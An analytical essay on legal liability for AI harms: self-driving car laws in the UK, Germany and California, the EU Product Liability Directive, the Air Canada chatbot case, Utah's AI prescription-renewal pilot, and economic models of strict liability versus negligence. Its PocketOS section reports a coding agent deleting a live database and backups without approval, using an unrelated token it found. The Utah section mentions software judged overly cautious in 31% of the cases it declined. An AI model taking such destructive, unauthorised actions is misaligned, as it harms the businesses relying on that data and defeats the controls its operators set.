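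Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the "user-in-charge" is the person sitting where they could take the controls while the car drives itself. They commit no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. They lose this immunity if the car asks them to take over and they fail to do so in time, which fits the Level 3 arrangement described earlier. They are still responsible for things other than driving, such as having insurance.

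Responsibility for the driving passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer. It must keep the car safe and legal on the road, and regulators can fine it or suspend its authorisation. A car that travels with no user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator. The Act would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe, because a test driver supervising an experimental system is not a user-in-charge of an authorised car.

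Most drivers cannot use this immunity yet. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it aimed to implement the 2024 Act fully in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. The insurance rule has been in force since 2021, but it applies only to vehicles the government has recognised as self-driving.

Under Germany's strict liability rule for cars, the keeper, normally the owner or the company that runs the vehicle, pays for injuries the car causes even if nobody drove carelessly. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event. Germany kept this rule when it legalised driverless vehicles in approved areas in 2021, so a pedestrian hit by a driverless bus has much the same claim as one hit by a bus with a driver. The law caps compensation for deaths and injuries in one accident at €10 million if the vehicle was driving itself,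 twice the normal limit.

German law also requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, so most of its manoeuvres are fully delegated, much like those of Waymo's cars. The keeper must buy insurance that also covers the supervisor's mistakes.

California's AB 316 is much narrower, although it covers every kind of AI. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law removes the "choice" argument that the UK taskforce expects English judges to reject. It does not make anyone liable who otherwise would not be. The defendant can still argue that it took care, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly to blame, as Tesla argued about the driver in *Benavides*.

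### The EU's new rules for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. This closes the gap that may leave a British patient without compensation. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Software already on the market by then generally stays under the 1985 directive, which does not clearly cover it. A substantial later modification can bring that software under the new rules.

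A patient in the EU would have to prove that the renewal software was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

Unexpected behaviour is less of an excuse under the directive than under English negligence law. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer can still escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict this defence for some products. A developer might argue that nobody yet knows how to find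 certain faults in large models, but courts have not decided how far to accept that argument.

The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not a company's lost profits. It exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It also does not make a clinic liable merely for using defective software, so a patient harmed by the clinic's decision to go without a doctor would still have to sue in negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make AI negligence claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it.

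Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a state misses that deadline, victims generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company until the state has implemented it.

### Companies that disown what their AI wrote

Some companies have tried to disown their chatbots' statements. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

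In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave a customer. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Air Canada also pointed out that another page on the site gave the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

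The case is well known despite its small award, but it is weak legal authority because the tribunal handles minor disputes and its decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot was also doing a simple task, describing a policy that the airline controlled and could easily have checked.

English judges might well reach the same result. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports the taskforce's view that a business may represent that statements made through its website, including by a chatbot, carry its authority. A service that merely passes on text it has clearly labelled as AI-generated is less likely to be responsible for its accuracy. The victim's claim would then concern carelessness in the chatbot's design, testing or deployment, as well as the false statement.

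In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court in Germany issued an interim order barring xAI from repeating a false claim that its chatbot Grok had posted on X about how the campaign group Campact was funded. The court treated the post as xAI's own because it appeared on the company's account. That reasoning applies less clearly to a chatbot that answers a single user in private.

### The deleted PocketOS database

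An agent that takes actions can do more damage than one that only writes text, and more companies may share the blame. PocketOS sells booking software to car-rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

By Crane's account, the agent was working on a test version of the system when it ran into a problem with its login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token, a kind of password for software, that it found in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web addresses but also permitted deletion. The command removed the live data and the backups stored on the same volume. Nobody approved the command, so the deletion was fully delegated,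 whatever the developers had intended.

PocketOS's most recent separate backup was about three months old, and customers were arriving at rental businesses that no longer had their bookings. Railway later recovered the data, which greatly reduced the loss. The table shows claims the businesses involved could have considered if Railway had not recovered it.

| Possible defendant | Who might sue, and why | Main obstacle |
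|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Rental businesses, for breaking its contract or storing a powerful token carelessly | PocketOS's terms may limit what it owes |
| Cursor's developer | PocketOS, for letting the agent run a destructive command without approval | Its terms of service, and PocketOS's own carelessness with the token |
| Anthropic | PocketOS, for negligent design of the model | Financial loss, a general-purpose model, and probably no direct contract about this use |
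| Railway | PocketOS, for issuing tokens with excessive powers and storing backups with the original data | Its terms of service, and the fact that the command carried a valid token |
| The person who started the agent | Rental businesses, for careless use of it | Probably no personal duty to protect them from financial loss |

The rental businesses would have the simplest claim because they had a contract with PocketOS. PocketOS could not escape liability under that contract by blaming an agent it had chosen to use. It would then have to recover its losses from larger companies whose standard terms probably favour them.

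Those terms could matter more than any finding of fault. Suppose PocketOS had lost $100,000 and a court put 40% of the blame on PocketOS, 35% on Railway and 25% on Cursor's developer. Railway's share would be $35,000. But if PocketOS paid Railway $200 a month and a valid clause limited damages to a year's fees, Railway would owe only $2,400.

The new laws would help PocketOS very little. Under AB 316, Cursor's developer and Anthropic could not argue in a California court that the agent had acted autonomously, but they could still argue that the exposed token caused the harm. The EU directive would not help at all, because only individuals can claim under it and it does not cover data used for professional purposes.

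Foreseeability would probably not be the main obstacle, since developers already knew that coding agents sometimes delete things they shouldn't. It is harder to decide which precaution a reasonable company would have taken. A token with fewer permissions, a confirmation step for deletions, or a backup stored elsewhere would each have prevented the loss, and each company could say that another should have taken its precaution first.

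### Utah's plan to remove the doctor

Utah is testing AI prescription renewals that start out supervised and are planned to become fully delegated. A 2024 state law lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waive certain rules so companies can test products. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI service called Doctronic. The patient chooses a drug, answers questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

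*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot launched with 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The software can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but cannot start a new drug, change the treatment or handle controlled substances. It has to ask about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and pass complicated cases to a doctor.

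*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) describes three phases of the pilot. In Phase One, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In Phase Two, the renewal goes out first and a doctor reviews it soon afterwards. In Phase Three, doctors check only a random sample. Full delegation therefore begins in Phase Two.

Accounts differ on how cases are counted and how many are reviewed. Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company, reports 250 patients in Phase One and 1,000 in Phase Two, with every decision reviewed. Nonalgorithmic reports that the first 250 requests are counted separately for each group of medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in Phase Two. Depending on which account is right, a patient in Phase Two might be certain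 of a later review or have only a one-in-ten chance of one.

The pilot was still in Phase One about seven months after its launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. The company had told the Associated Press in July that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Nonalgorithmic's November account mentions no such move and says the state was still reviewing the results. The public record shows that Utah has approved a plan for autonomous renewals, but does not yet show that any have been issued.

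### What the Utah results measure

In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. For every 1,000 requests, that is 720 recommendations, of which the first doctor accepted about 655. In the other 65 or so, the first doctor wanted more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor eventually approved 97% of the recommendations, and neither approved the other 3%, or about 22 per 1,000 requests.

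The 91% figure is a better guide to how often an ordinary supervisor would agree than the 97% Doctronic has publicised. A second opinion sought only after a disagreement can only raise the agreement rate. A second doctor might have objected to some of the 655 accepted renewals if they had reviewed those too.

The doctors could also have agreed with Doctronic's software when it was wrong. They worked for the company and judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, so they could have missed anything it failed to ask about. The experiments on supervision showed that people often approve a machine's wrong suggestions. The state's AI office has begun an independent review, which relies on 10 volunteer clinicians, according to Nonalgorithmic.

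Doctors considered the software overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined and passed to them. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save patients trouble, but it would also change the system whose safety Phase One was meant to establish, so the agreement rates would have to be measured again.

Nonalgorithmic gives later figures, for January to September, from an investigation published by the radio station KUER. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, two doctors disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. If those 13 were among the completed renewals, doctors objected to at least one in 46. The company reports no adverse events, as one would hope while a doctor can still stop a bad renewal. In Phase Two, the same 13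 prescriptions would have gone to a pharmacy before anyone objected.

### The dispute over Utah's safeguards

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned of only after it began. Officials refused the next day, arguing that the program already met the standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. This is a good defence of Phase One but not of the later phases, which remove that safeguard.

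Much of the medical criticism concerns information the software lacks. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told the Associated Press that patients' circumstances have often changed when they return after six months. In *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Jaiswal and colleagues note that public documents do not show that the system can read laboratory results or doctors' notes. In a passage quoted by Nonalgorithmic, they add that the system's rules cannot escalate a case based on data it does not receive. The American College of Physicians (2026) also wrote to the board to urge strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

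In a May policy memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that existing renewals are often no better informed. Doctors covering for colleagues approve long queues of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from dispensing records alone. About 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, so requiring a full medical record would exclude many of the people who might benefit most. The office preferred that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records and note why any of them declined.

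The comparison is fair but limited. The alternative to Doctronic may be a hurried doctor or no tablets at all, but the office conceded that a patient's history matters most in chronic illness. The office also relied on the drug list excluding medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet in the same memorandum it proposed requiring recent test results for several drugs on the list, including chlorthalidone, a common blood-pressure tablet. It recommended removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list.

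Utah has also allowed another company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. In October it added three more pilots, including one for first acne prescriptions, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, considers most of the drugs in the Doctronic pilot low-risk but warns that one approval can quickly lead to much broader use.

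### Who would pay an injured patient in Utah

In Phase One, a patient harmed by a careless renewal can bring an ordinary malpractice claim against the doctor who approved it. From Phase Two on, no doctor approves renewals beforehand. A doctor who reviewed the renewal only afterward, or who checked a sample that didn't include it, would have a good argument that they did not cause the injury. The patient would mainly have to sue Doctronic, which both developed and deployed the AI.

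Mello says courts have not decided how to handle such a claim, mostly because no one has brought one. A judge could compare the software with a competent doctor, as in a malpractice case, or ask whether it was a defective product. The malpractice approach would help a patient whose prescription renewal any doctor would have refused. In a product defect case, the patient might need an expert to explain how a better design would have avoided the mistake.

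Doctronic's terms of service also make it harder for patients to recover their losses. In May the AI office found that the terms denied any doctor–patient relationship, said the company could not be held liable for malpractice, and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who paid $4 per renewal and lost $40,000 could recover at most $200, or 0.5 per cent. The office proposed deleting the first two provisions for AI renewals and lifting the limit.

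It is unclear whether Doctronic has made those changes. At the end of August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that denied the relationship, capped damages and sent disputes to individual arbitration. They also reported that the state had exempted the company from the usual duty to keep a medical record for each patient and provide it on request, which could make a mistake harder to prove. However, the state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, and a court might refuse to enforce terms that block them.

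Doctronic says it has the first malpractice insurance policy for an AI. The policy makes it more likely that a patient who wins a claim can be paid. But liability insurance normally pays only what the company legally owes, so if the $200 limit is valid, it also caps what the insurer pays the patient.

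## Where should liability fall for supervised and for fully delegated tasks?

A developer that owes an injured patient at most $200 has little financial reason to prevent the next injury. Economists who study liability look for the rule that minimizes the combined cost of harm and prevention. They accept some harm because preventing the last few errors may cost more than the errors themselves. *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) recommends placing liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. Several parties should be liable if each one's precautions are worth what they cost.

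This test favours making the developer pay by default for both supervised and fully delegated tasks. In a supervised task, the supervisor would pay only if they skipped a check worth making. In a fully delegated task, the deployer would pay if leaving the AI unsupervised was careless.

### A worked example

Suppose each error costs a third party $100,000. The AI errs in 2% of tasks, but the developer can reduce this to 1% by spending $400 per task on design and testing. A supervisor can review each task for $300, which catches half of the errors.

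If neither party takes care, the expected harm is 2% of $100,000, or $2,000 per task. If both do, they spend $700 and errors get through in 0.5% of tasks, which adds $500 of expected harm. The total of $1,200 is the lowest available. The table also shows what happens if review catches only a tenth of the errors.

| Who takes care | Total cost per task if review catches half | Total cost per task if review catches a tenth |
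|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Developer only | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Supervisor only | $1,300 | $2,100 |
| Both | $1,200 | $1,600 |

When review catches a tenth of the errors, it costs $300 but prevents at most $200 of harm, so the best course is for the developer to take care and for nobody to review the tasks.

### What each rule leads people to do

We first assume that the developer and the supervisor have no contract with each other, that both can afford to pay damages, and that neither can hide carelessness from a court.

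If only the supervisor is liable, the developer has no financial reason to spend the $400 that would halve the $2,000 of harm. If review catches half of the errors, the supervisor will pay $300 for it because it prevents $1,000 of harm, and the total cost is $1,300. If review catches only a tenth of the errors, it prevents just $200 of harm, so the supervisor won't pay for it. Neither party then takes any care, and the total cost is $2,000.

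If only the developer is liable, and its liability is strict, it spends $400 to avoid $1,000 of liability. The supervisor has no financial reason to review anything, so the total cost is $1,400 whether review would be weak or effective. That is the lowest possible total when review is weak, but $200 more than the lowest possible when review is effective.

Now suppose the developer is strictly liable but has a defence if the supervisor was negligent, in which case the supervisor pays. Under Judge Hand's test from the barge case, skipping a review that catches half the errors is negligent, because the $300 review prevents $500 of harm even after the developer has taken care. The supervisor therefore pays $300 for the review to avoid $1,000 of expected liability. The developer remains liable for errors that a careful review misses, so it spends $400 on care to reduce that expected liability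 from $1,000 to $500.

If review catches only a tenth of the errors, the supervisor can skip it without being negligent. The developer then pays for every error, so it again finds the $400 worth spending. Both parties do what keeps the total cost lowest, whichever catch rate applies.

| Who is liable | Total if review catches half | Total if review catches a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor alone | $1,300 | $2,000 |
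| Developer alone, strictly | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Developer strictly, unless the supervisor was negligent | $1,200 | $1,400 |

With these costs and a careful developer, due care requires review once it catches more than 30% of errors. The participants who fixed 39% of the silent defects in an agent's code would pass that threshold, but Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, would not. The dollar amounts are illustrative, but a court could make the same comparison if it knew the cost of a review and the supervisor's measured catch rate.

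The court would also need the false override rate. Suppose the supervisor wrongly changes 3% of correct outputs, and each false override costs $10,000. Review would then add about $297 of harm per task. With the $300 cost of reviewing, the total would be about $597, which is more than the $500 that review saves by catching half of the errors, so it would not be worth requiring.

Buiten and colleagues show that fixed shares of liability weaken everyone's incentives, though splitting every loss equally might seem fairer. In the example, if the developer has taken care, a supervisor who bears half of each loss gains only $250 from a $300 review. If the supervisor is reviewing, a developer who bears the other half gains only $250 from care that costs $400. As a result, only one of them will take care. Comparative fault avoids much of this problem if courts assign no share to a party that took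 reasonable care.

### Contracts, bankruptcy and missing evidence

Contracts can correct a bad liability rule. Suppose a hospital is solely liable for a system whose errors its doctors rarely catch. If better design would save the hospital $1,000 per task and cost the developer $400, the hospital could offer the developer more than $400 per task to provide it. This works best for a large buyer that can test the system and negotiate. A driver cannot negotiate with Tesla, and a pedestrian has no contract with either of them. A small company such as PocketOS usually accepts its suppliers' standard terms.

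Bargaining is also harder when nobody can observe who took care. A fault in a self-driving car's sensors or software may cause a crash. If a court cannot tell which supplier was careless and divides the loss between them, each supplier receives only part of the benefit of its own care. Buiten and colleagues suggest holding a party fully liable if it cannot prove that it took care. Test records and logs could then protect a careful company, so companies would have a reason to keep them.

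Bankruptcy weakens liability because a company cannot lose more than it has. If a developer could pay at most $30,000 per error, reducing errors from 2% to 1% would save it $300 in liability, less than the $400 cost. The reduction would be worthwhile only if the developer could pay more than $40,000 per error, or more than $80,000 if a supervisor already catches half of the errors. A fault that affects thousands of copies of the same software could bring so many claims at once that even a fairly large developer could not pay them all.

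A negligence defence also depends on courts recognising negligent supervision. In the example, a supervisor who skips a worthwhile review faces $1,000 of expected liability per task. If courts detected only one careless supervisor in four, the expected liability would fall to $250, and skipping the review would be cheaper than spending $300 on it.

A further difficulty is that victims must usually prove a more than 50% chance that careful review would have prevented the injury. A review that costs $300 and catches 40% of errors, preventing $400 of harm, is worth doing, but no victim could meet that test. A supervisor could therefore skip every such review without paying damages. The example's catch rate of exactly 50% would also fall short.

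Courts could instead make the negligent party pay in proportion to the risk it added. Buiten and colleagues give the example of a system that should fail 1% of the time but fails 5% of the time. Four-fifths of the risk comes from carelessness, so a party responsible for a €1 million loss would pay €800,000. Under the same method, a supervisor who skipped a review that catches 40% of errors would pay $40,000 of each $100,000 loss. The expected payment would be $400 per task, enough to make the $300 review worthwhile. The method requires reliable estimates of the error rates with and without proper care, which courts seldom have.

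### When nobody supervises the AI

If review caught half of the errors, removing the supervisor would save the deployer $300 per task in review costs but add $500 of expected harm. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, the deployer would still have a reason to remove the supervisor. The negligence defence should therefore extend to deployers, so that a deployer pays for carelessly choosing full delegation. If review caught only a tenth of the errors, removing the supervisor would add $100 of expected harm, less than the $300 saved, and would not be negligent.

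The deployer also controls where and how the AI works, which is why Buiten and colleagues consider it appropriate for operators to bear some liability. A clinic that lets renewal software handle drugs the software was not tested on creates a risk that the developer may be unable to prevent. But it would be wrong to blame the clinic for an error merely because no human was present if a human would almost never have caught it.

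When the developer and the deployer are the same company, as with Waymo and Doctronic, strict liability needs no defence for negligent delegation, because that company pays for design, review and the harm from any remaining errors. In the example, the company would pay for a review that catches half of the errors and drop one that catches a tenth.

### Why a safer AI may go unused

Strict liability for harms caused by AI can discourage companies from replacing people with a safer AI. Suppose a company's human staff cause 50 harms a year and courts find negligence in 20 of them. The company pays for those 20, and the victims of the other 30 bear their own losses. An AI would cause only 30 harms, but the company would pay for all 30, either directly or through the price the developer charges.

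If each harm costs $100,000, switching to the AI reduces total harm from $5 million to $3 million but raises the company's liability from $2 million to $3 million. Keeping the humans is therefore cheaper for the company unless the AI saves at least $1 million in wages or other costs.

In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) argues that American law creates this problem by judging people under negligence and machines under strict product liability. The real difference is smaller than in the example, because a product liability claim normally requires a defect, not just an injury. It would be that large if legislators made AI companies pay for every harm while leaving the rules for people unchanged.

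Abbott also shows why replacing people with AI may prevent more harm than improving the AI. Suppose a person and an AI each drive 10 billion miles. The person causes one death per 100 million miles and the AI causes one per billion, for a total of 110 deaths. Making the AI ten times safer would reduce the total to 101, while replacing the person with a second copy of the original AI would reduce it to 20. This supports encouraging adoption while many people still do the task, but it doesn't justify accepting avoidable errors after the AI has replaced them.

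The adoption problem disappears once the AI is safe enough. In the example, an AI that caused fewer than 20 harms would cost less in liability than the human staff, even if every harm had to be paid for. If an AI reduced harms by 82%, the reduction in injury crashes reported for Waymo, it would cause about nine. OpenAI's o1 model made about 26% fewer diagnostic errors than doctors on the real emergency cases described earlier, well short of the 60% reduction this example requires. The problem is therefore most likely to affect systems that are better than people but still make many mistakes.

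*Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) called manufacturers' concerns about liability one of the greatest obstacles to faster deployment of driverless cars. Waymo has expanded since then, so American liability law did not stop a wealthy company with a very safe car, though it may have delayed Waymo or kept smaller companies out.

Legislators could close the gap by holding the AI to a negligence standard, or by making the company pay for all 50 harms its staff cause. Either change would remove the company's financial reason to keep the more dangerous arrangement. The second would also compensate every victim. Germany's strict liability rule for cars is close to this second option.

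### How liability affects the amount of an activity

People can reduce harm by taking more care on each task or by doing the task less often. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that negligence law gives them too little reason to do the task less often. A taxi company that always takes reasonable care avoids liability, although careful taxis still injure some pedestrians. Its fares do not include the cost of those injuries, so passengers take too many rides. Under strict liability, the company pays for the injuries and raises its fares to cover them, so passengers give up rides that they value at less than the full cost.

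The same reasoning applies to a fully delegated task. Suppose the developer spends $400 on care and $100 on running the AI, leaving $1,000 of expected harm. Under negligence, a careful developer can charge $500. A customer who values the result at $800 will buy it, although the full cost to society is $1,500. Under strict liability the price would be about $1,500 and the customer would decline.

This matters for AI because a task that becomes cheap may become much more common. An agent might send thousands of messages that no employee would have had time to write. Strict liability discourages such extra tasks when their harm exceeds their value. But if the AI replaces people at an existing task, a customer who declines the AI may hire a more dangerous human whose price leaves out most of the harm. Shavell's argument therefore supports strict liability for AI most clearly when the human alternative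 faces strict liability too. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues that courts are wrong to apply strict liability only to dangerous activities that are uncommon.

Strict liability with a defence based on the victim's negligence encourages pedestrians to cross carefully, but not to walk less. Shavell proved that no rule based only on each party's care and the harm done can give both sides the right incentives. Strict liability is better if limiting driving is more important than limiting walking.

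The need for liability to protect customers depends largely on whether they understand the risk. Diners who know exactly how likely each restaurant is to poison them will avoid the dangerous ones even if restaurants owe no damages. Few patients could judge a prescription service that way. If they underestimate its errors, strict liability can make the price reflect the expected harm without patients having to know the risk.

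When two driverless cars collide, making the owners compensate each other leaves neither bearing the full cost of the crash. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, imagines a crash in which two owners each lose $25,000. With no liability, each bears their own loss. If each must compensate the other, each recovers their own $25,000 loss but pays $25,000 for the other's, so each still bears $25,000. Making manufacturers pay changes little, because they pass the cost on through mileage fees. The crash costs society $50,000, but each owner considers only half of that when choosing a car or deciding how far to travel.

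Shavell would have the responsible party pay damages to the state instead of the victim. Each owner would then bear their own $25,000 loss and pay $25,000 in damages, and so would face the full cost. But victims would need their own insurance and would have less reason to bring claims that expose dangerous cars. The result also depends on all cars being driverless and colliding with each other. When a driverless car hits a pedestrian, ordinary strict liability does add a cost that the manufacturer would otherwise avoid.

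### Strict liability for delegated tasks

The simplest reform would make the developer or deployer pay for any harm a fully delegated AI causes. Buiten and colleagues favour strict liability for rare failures that harm many people at once, such as a software fault across a whole fleet. A court would struggle to decide how often a well-designed system should fail, but it can usually measure the harm. But developers would expect to pay more than under a negligence rule, so some might abandon a product that would have reduced harm overall, especially if its benefits went mostly to people who do not pay for it.

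Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* sets out a scheme for highly automated cars in which manufacturers would finance a national fund to compensate people for bodily injuries. Victims would not have to prove that a component was faulty or an engineer careless. The effect on safety would depend on how the fund charged manufacturers. A flat charge per car sold would make the makers of safer cars subsidise the others, whereas charges based on each maker's injury record would reward safety.

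Rachum-Twaig (2020) argues that strict liability, negligence and compulsory no-fault insurance are each inadequate for AI-based robots, partly because a robot's actions are almost inherently unforeseeable. Unforeseeability is a serious problem for negligence, because the victim must show that a careful company would have foreseen the harm. It is less serious for strict liability, because a developer that can't predict which cases its software will get wrong may still know from testing that it errs in about one in 100, and can set its price accordingly.

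Others doubt that a new regime is necessary. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, calls drastic proposals to replace conventional liability "ahistorical" and would instead make fault easier to prove. The title adapts *res ipsa loquitur*, a rule that the accident itself can be evidence of negligence. Detailed records from a driverless car could make this approach practical. It would help victims who cannot prove carelessness, but not those injured even though everyone was careful.

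### Judging AI as a reasonable person

Abbott would address the adoption problem by moving some AI from strict liability to negligence. The supplier would first have to prove that its system was, more likely than not, safer on average than a person. A court would then judge the AI's action by the standard of a reasonable person, regardless of how well the developer had designed the system, and the supplier would pay if the action was careless.

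Abbott compares two accidents in which a crane drops a steel frame on a passer-by. If a human operator misjudged the location, the victim has to prove negligence. If a computer controlling the crane made the same mistake, the supplier currently faces strict product liability. Abbott thinks negligence should apply in both cases, because the computer has taken over the operator's job. Strict liability would still apply if an ordinary crane fell over, because a person could not replace the crane itself.

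The proof of safety would concern the system's average performance, so Abbott would apply negligence even to a self-driving car that was worse than people in rain, provided it was safer overall. If the car had more fatal crashes than the supplier predicted and proved more dangerous than people, the court would return to strict liability. Suppliers would often control the data needed for this comparison, such as driverless mileage, so victims would struggle to challenge the suppliers' claims.

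A standard based on human conduct also works poorly for some AI errors. An image-reading system may miss a tumour because of a pattern no radiologist would notice, and comparing the system with a reasonable radiologist then does little to show whether the developer could have prevented the mistake. The standard works better if a Waymo car drives into a closed freeway lane in clear conditions and injures someone. A person who did the same would probably be careless, so Waymo would probably still be liable. Negligence would also leave some victims uncompensated, and the AI's price would not include their losses.

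Once AI becomes safer than people and practical to use, Abbott would judge people by the AI's standard. A driver could then be liable for a crash that a computer would have avoided but no human could have. Operators would pay for more of the harm their human staff cause, which would reduce the adoption problem. The standard would also make many blameless people liable, including those who could not afford the safer machine.

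Guerra and Pi (2015), in *Tort Law for Robots*, use an economic model to reach a partly similar conclusion. They find that a tailored negligence standard gives the right incentives for care while a technology is still spreading, but cannot correct the level of activity. Negligence is therefore easier to justify as a temporary rule than as a permanent one.

### Treating AI as a company's agent

When a clinic replaces an employed doctor with software, the patient can no longer hold the clinic vicariously liable for a doctor's mistakes. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would fill this gap by borrowing from the law of agency, which makes people answer for those who act on their behalf. Their main principle is that using an AI instead of a person should not lower anyone's duty of care.

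Because an AI has no intentions in the human sense, Ayres and Balkin would apply objective standards to its conduct. The people and companies behind it would owe the level of care the task already requires. This is usually reasonable care, but a company using AI to manage clients' money as a fiduciary would owe the highest standard. A company could also be liable for carelessly training, choosing or supervising the AI.

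This principle would remove much of the adoption problem. Suppose 40% of harms would count as negligent, whether a person or an AI caused them. The company would pay for 20 of its staff's 50 harms but only 12 of the AI's 30, so switching to the AI would reduce its bill. But the principle would leave 18 of the AI's victims to bear their own losses, and the AI's developer would have little financial reason to prevent those harms.

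Under agency-style liability, a victim's first claim is against the deployer, who is easy to identify but usually cannot retrain the model. Liability costs will influence the model's design only if the deployer has a claim against the developer or enough bargaining power to demand a better product. Ayres and Balkin partly answer this objection by proposing that developers also be liable for unreasonable design.

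Their approach does not require AI to become a legal person. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) similarly concludes that attributing an AI's conduct to others can serve the practical functions of legal personality. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency* (Kim, 2023) warns that describing AI as an autonomous wrongdoer can make people seem less able to control its risks than they are. Kim prefers to say that AI "mediates" harm between human choices and an injured person.

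Identifying the responsible human can still be difficult. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who finds legal personality neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations and other non-human legal persons, such as Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could find and question. An AI agent may have no such identifiable person. In that case, agency-style liability gives a victim nothing unless another rule requires someone to register the agent or guarantee payment.

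### Leaving the remaining loss with the manufacturer

The rule that performed best in the worked example closely resembles "manufacturer residual liability", which Guerra, Parisi and colleagues (2024) restate in *Robotic Torts*. Under this rule, operators and victims bear the losses their own negligence causes, and the manufacturer bears the rest. Parisi explains in *Liability or no liability?* that the manufacturer pays even if no defect or malfunction caused the accident. The rule goes further than the EU's new directive, which still requires a defect.

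The main reason to hold the manufacturer liable is that its research into safer software improves every copy. Courts cannot easily determine how much research would have been enough, so a negligence rule gives the manufacturer only a weak incentive to do more. If the manufacturer must pay for all the harm that still occurs, it gains from spending more on research as long as each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of harm.

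The manufacturer could limit excessive use by charging for each task according to its expected liability. In the worked example, the fee would be $500 if a supervisor caught half the errors and $1,000 if nobody reviewed the task. Without such a fee, a careful operator would bear none of the remaining harm and might use the AI too much.

Fees are harder to set for general-purpose models because a developer may not know whether a customer is using its model to draft advertisements or to adjust insulin doses. Charging every customer for the average risk would make harmless uses too expensive and dangerous ones too cheap. It may be better to place the remaining loss on the company that builds the medical product, which knows the use and can negotiate with the model's developer.

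The rule also gives manufacturers a reason to record what supervisors do, because a manufacturer is not liable if it can prove the supervisor was negligent. Good records would help courts, but a manufacturer might select those that make the supervisor look careless. Supervisors would need access to the same records to avoid becoming a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

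### Making supervision workable

The law could also require developers and deployers to make supervision workable. Buiten and colleagues cite the crashes of two Boeing 737 Max aircraft in 2018 and 2019, in which a faulty sensor reading triggered anti-stall software. The pilots were supposed to control the aircraft and might have to overrule the software, but Boeing had not told them about it or mentioned it in their manual.

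Better interfaces and working conditions can be worth paying for. If a redesign raised the supervisor's catch rate from a tenth to half, the lowest total cost in the worked example would fall from $1,400 to $1,200. The redesign would therefore be worth up to $200 per task to society.

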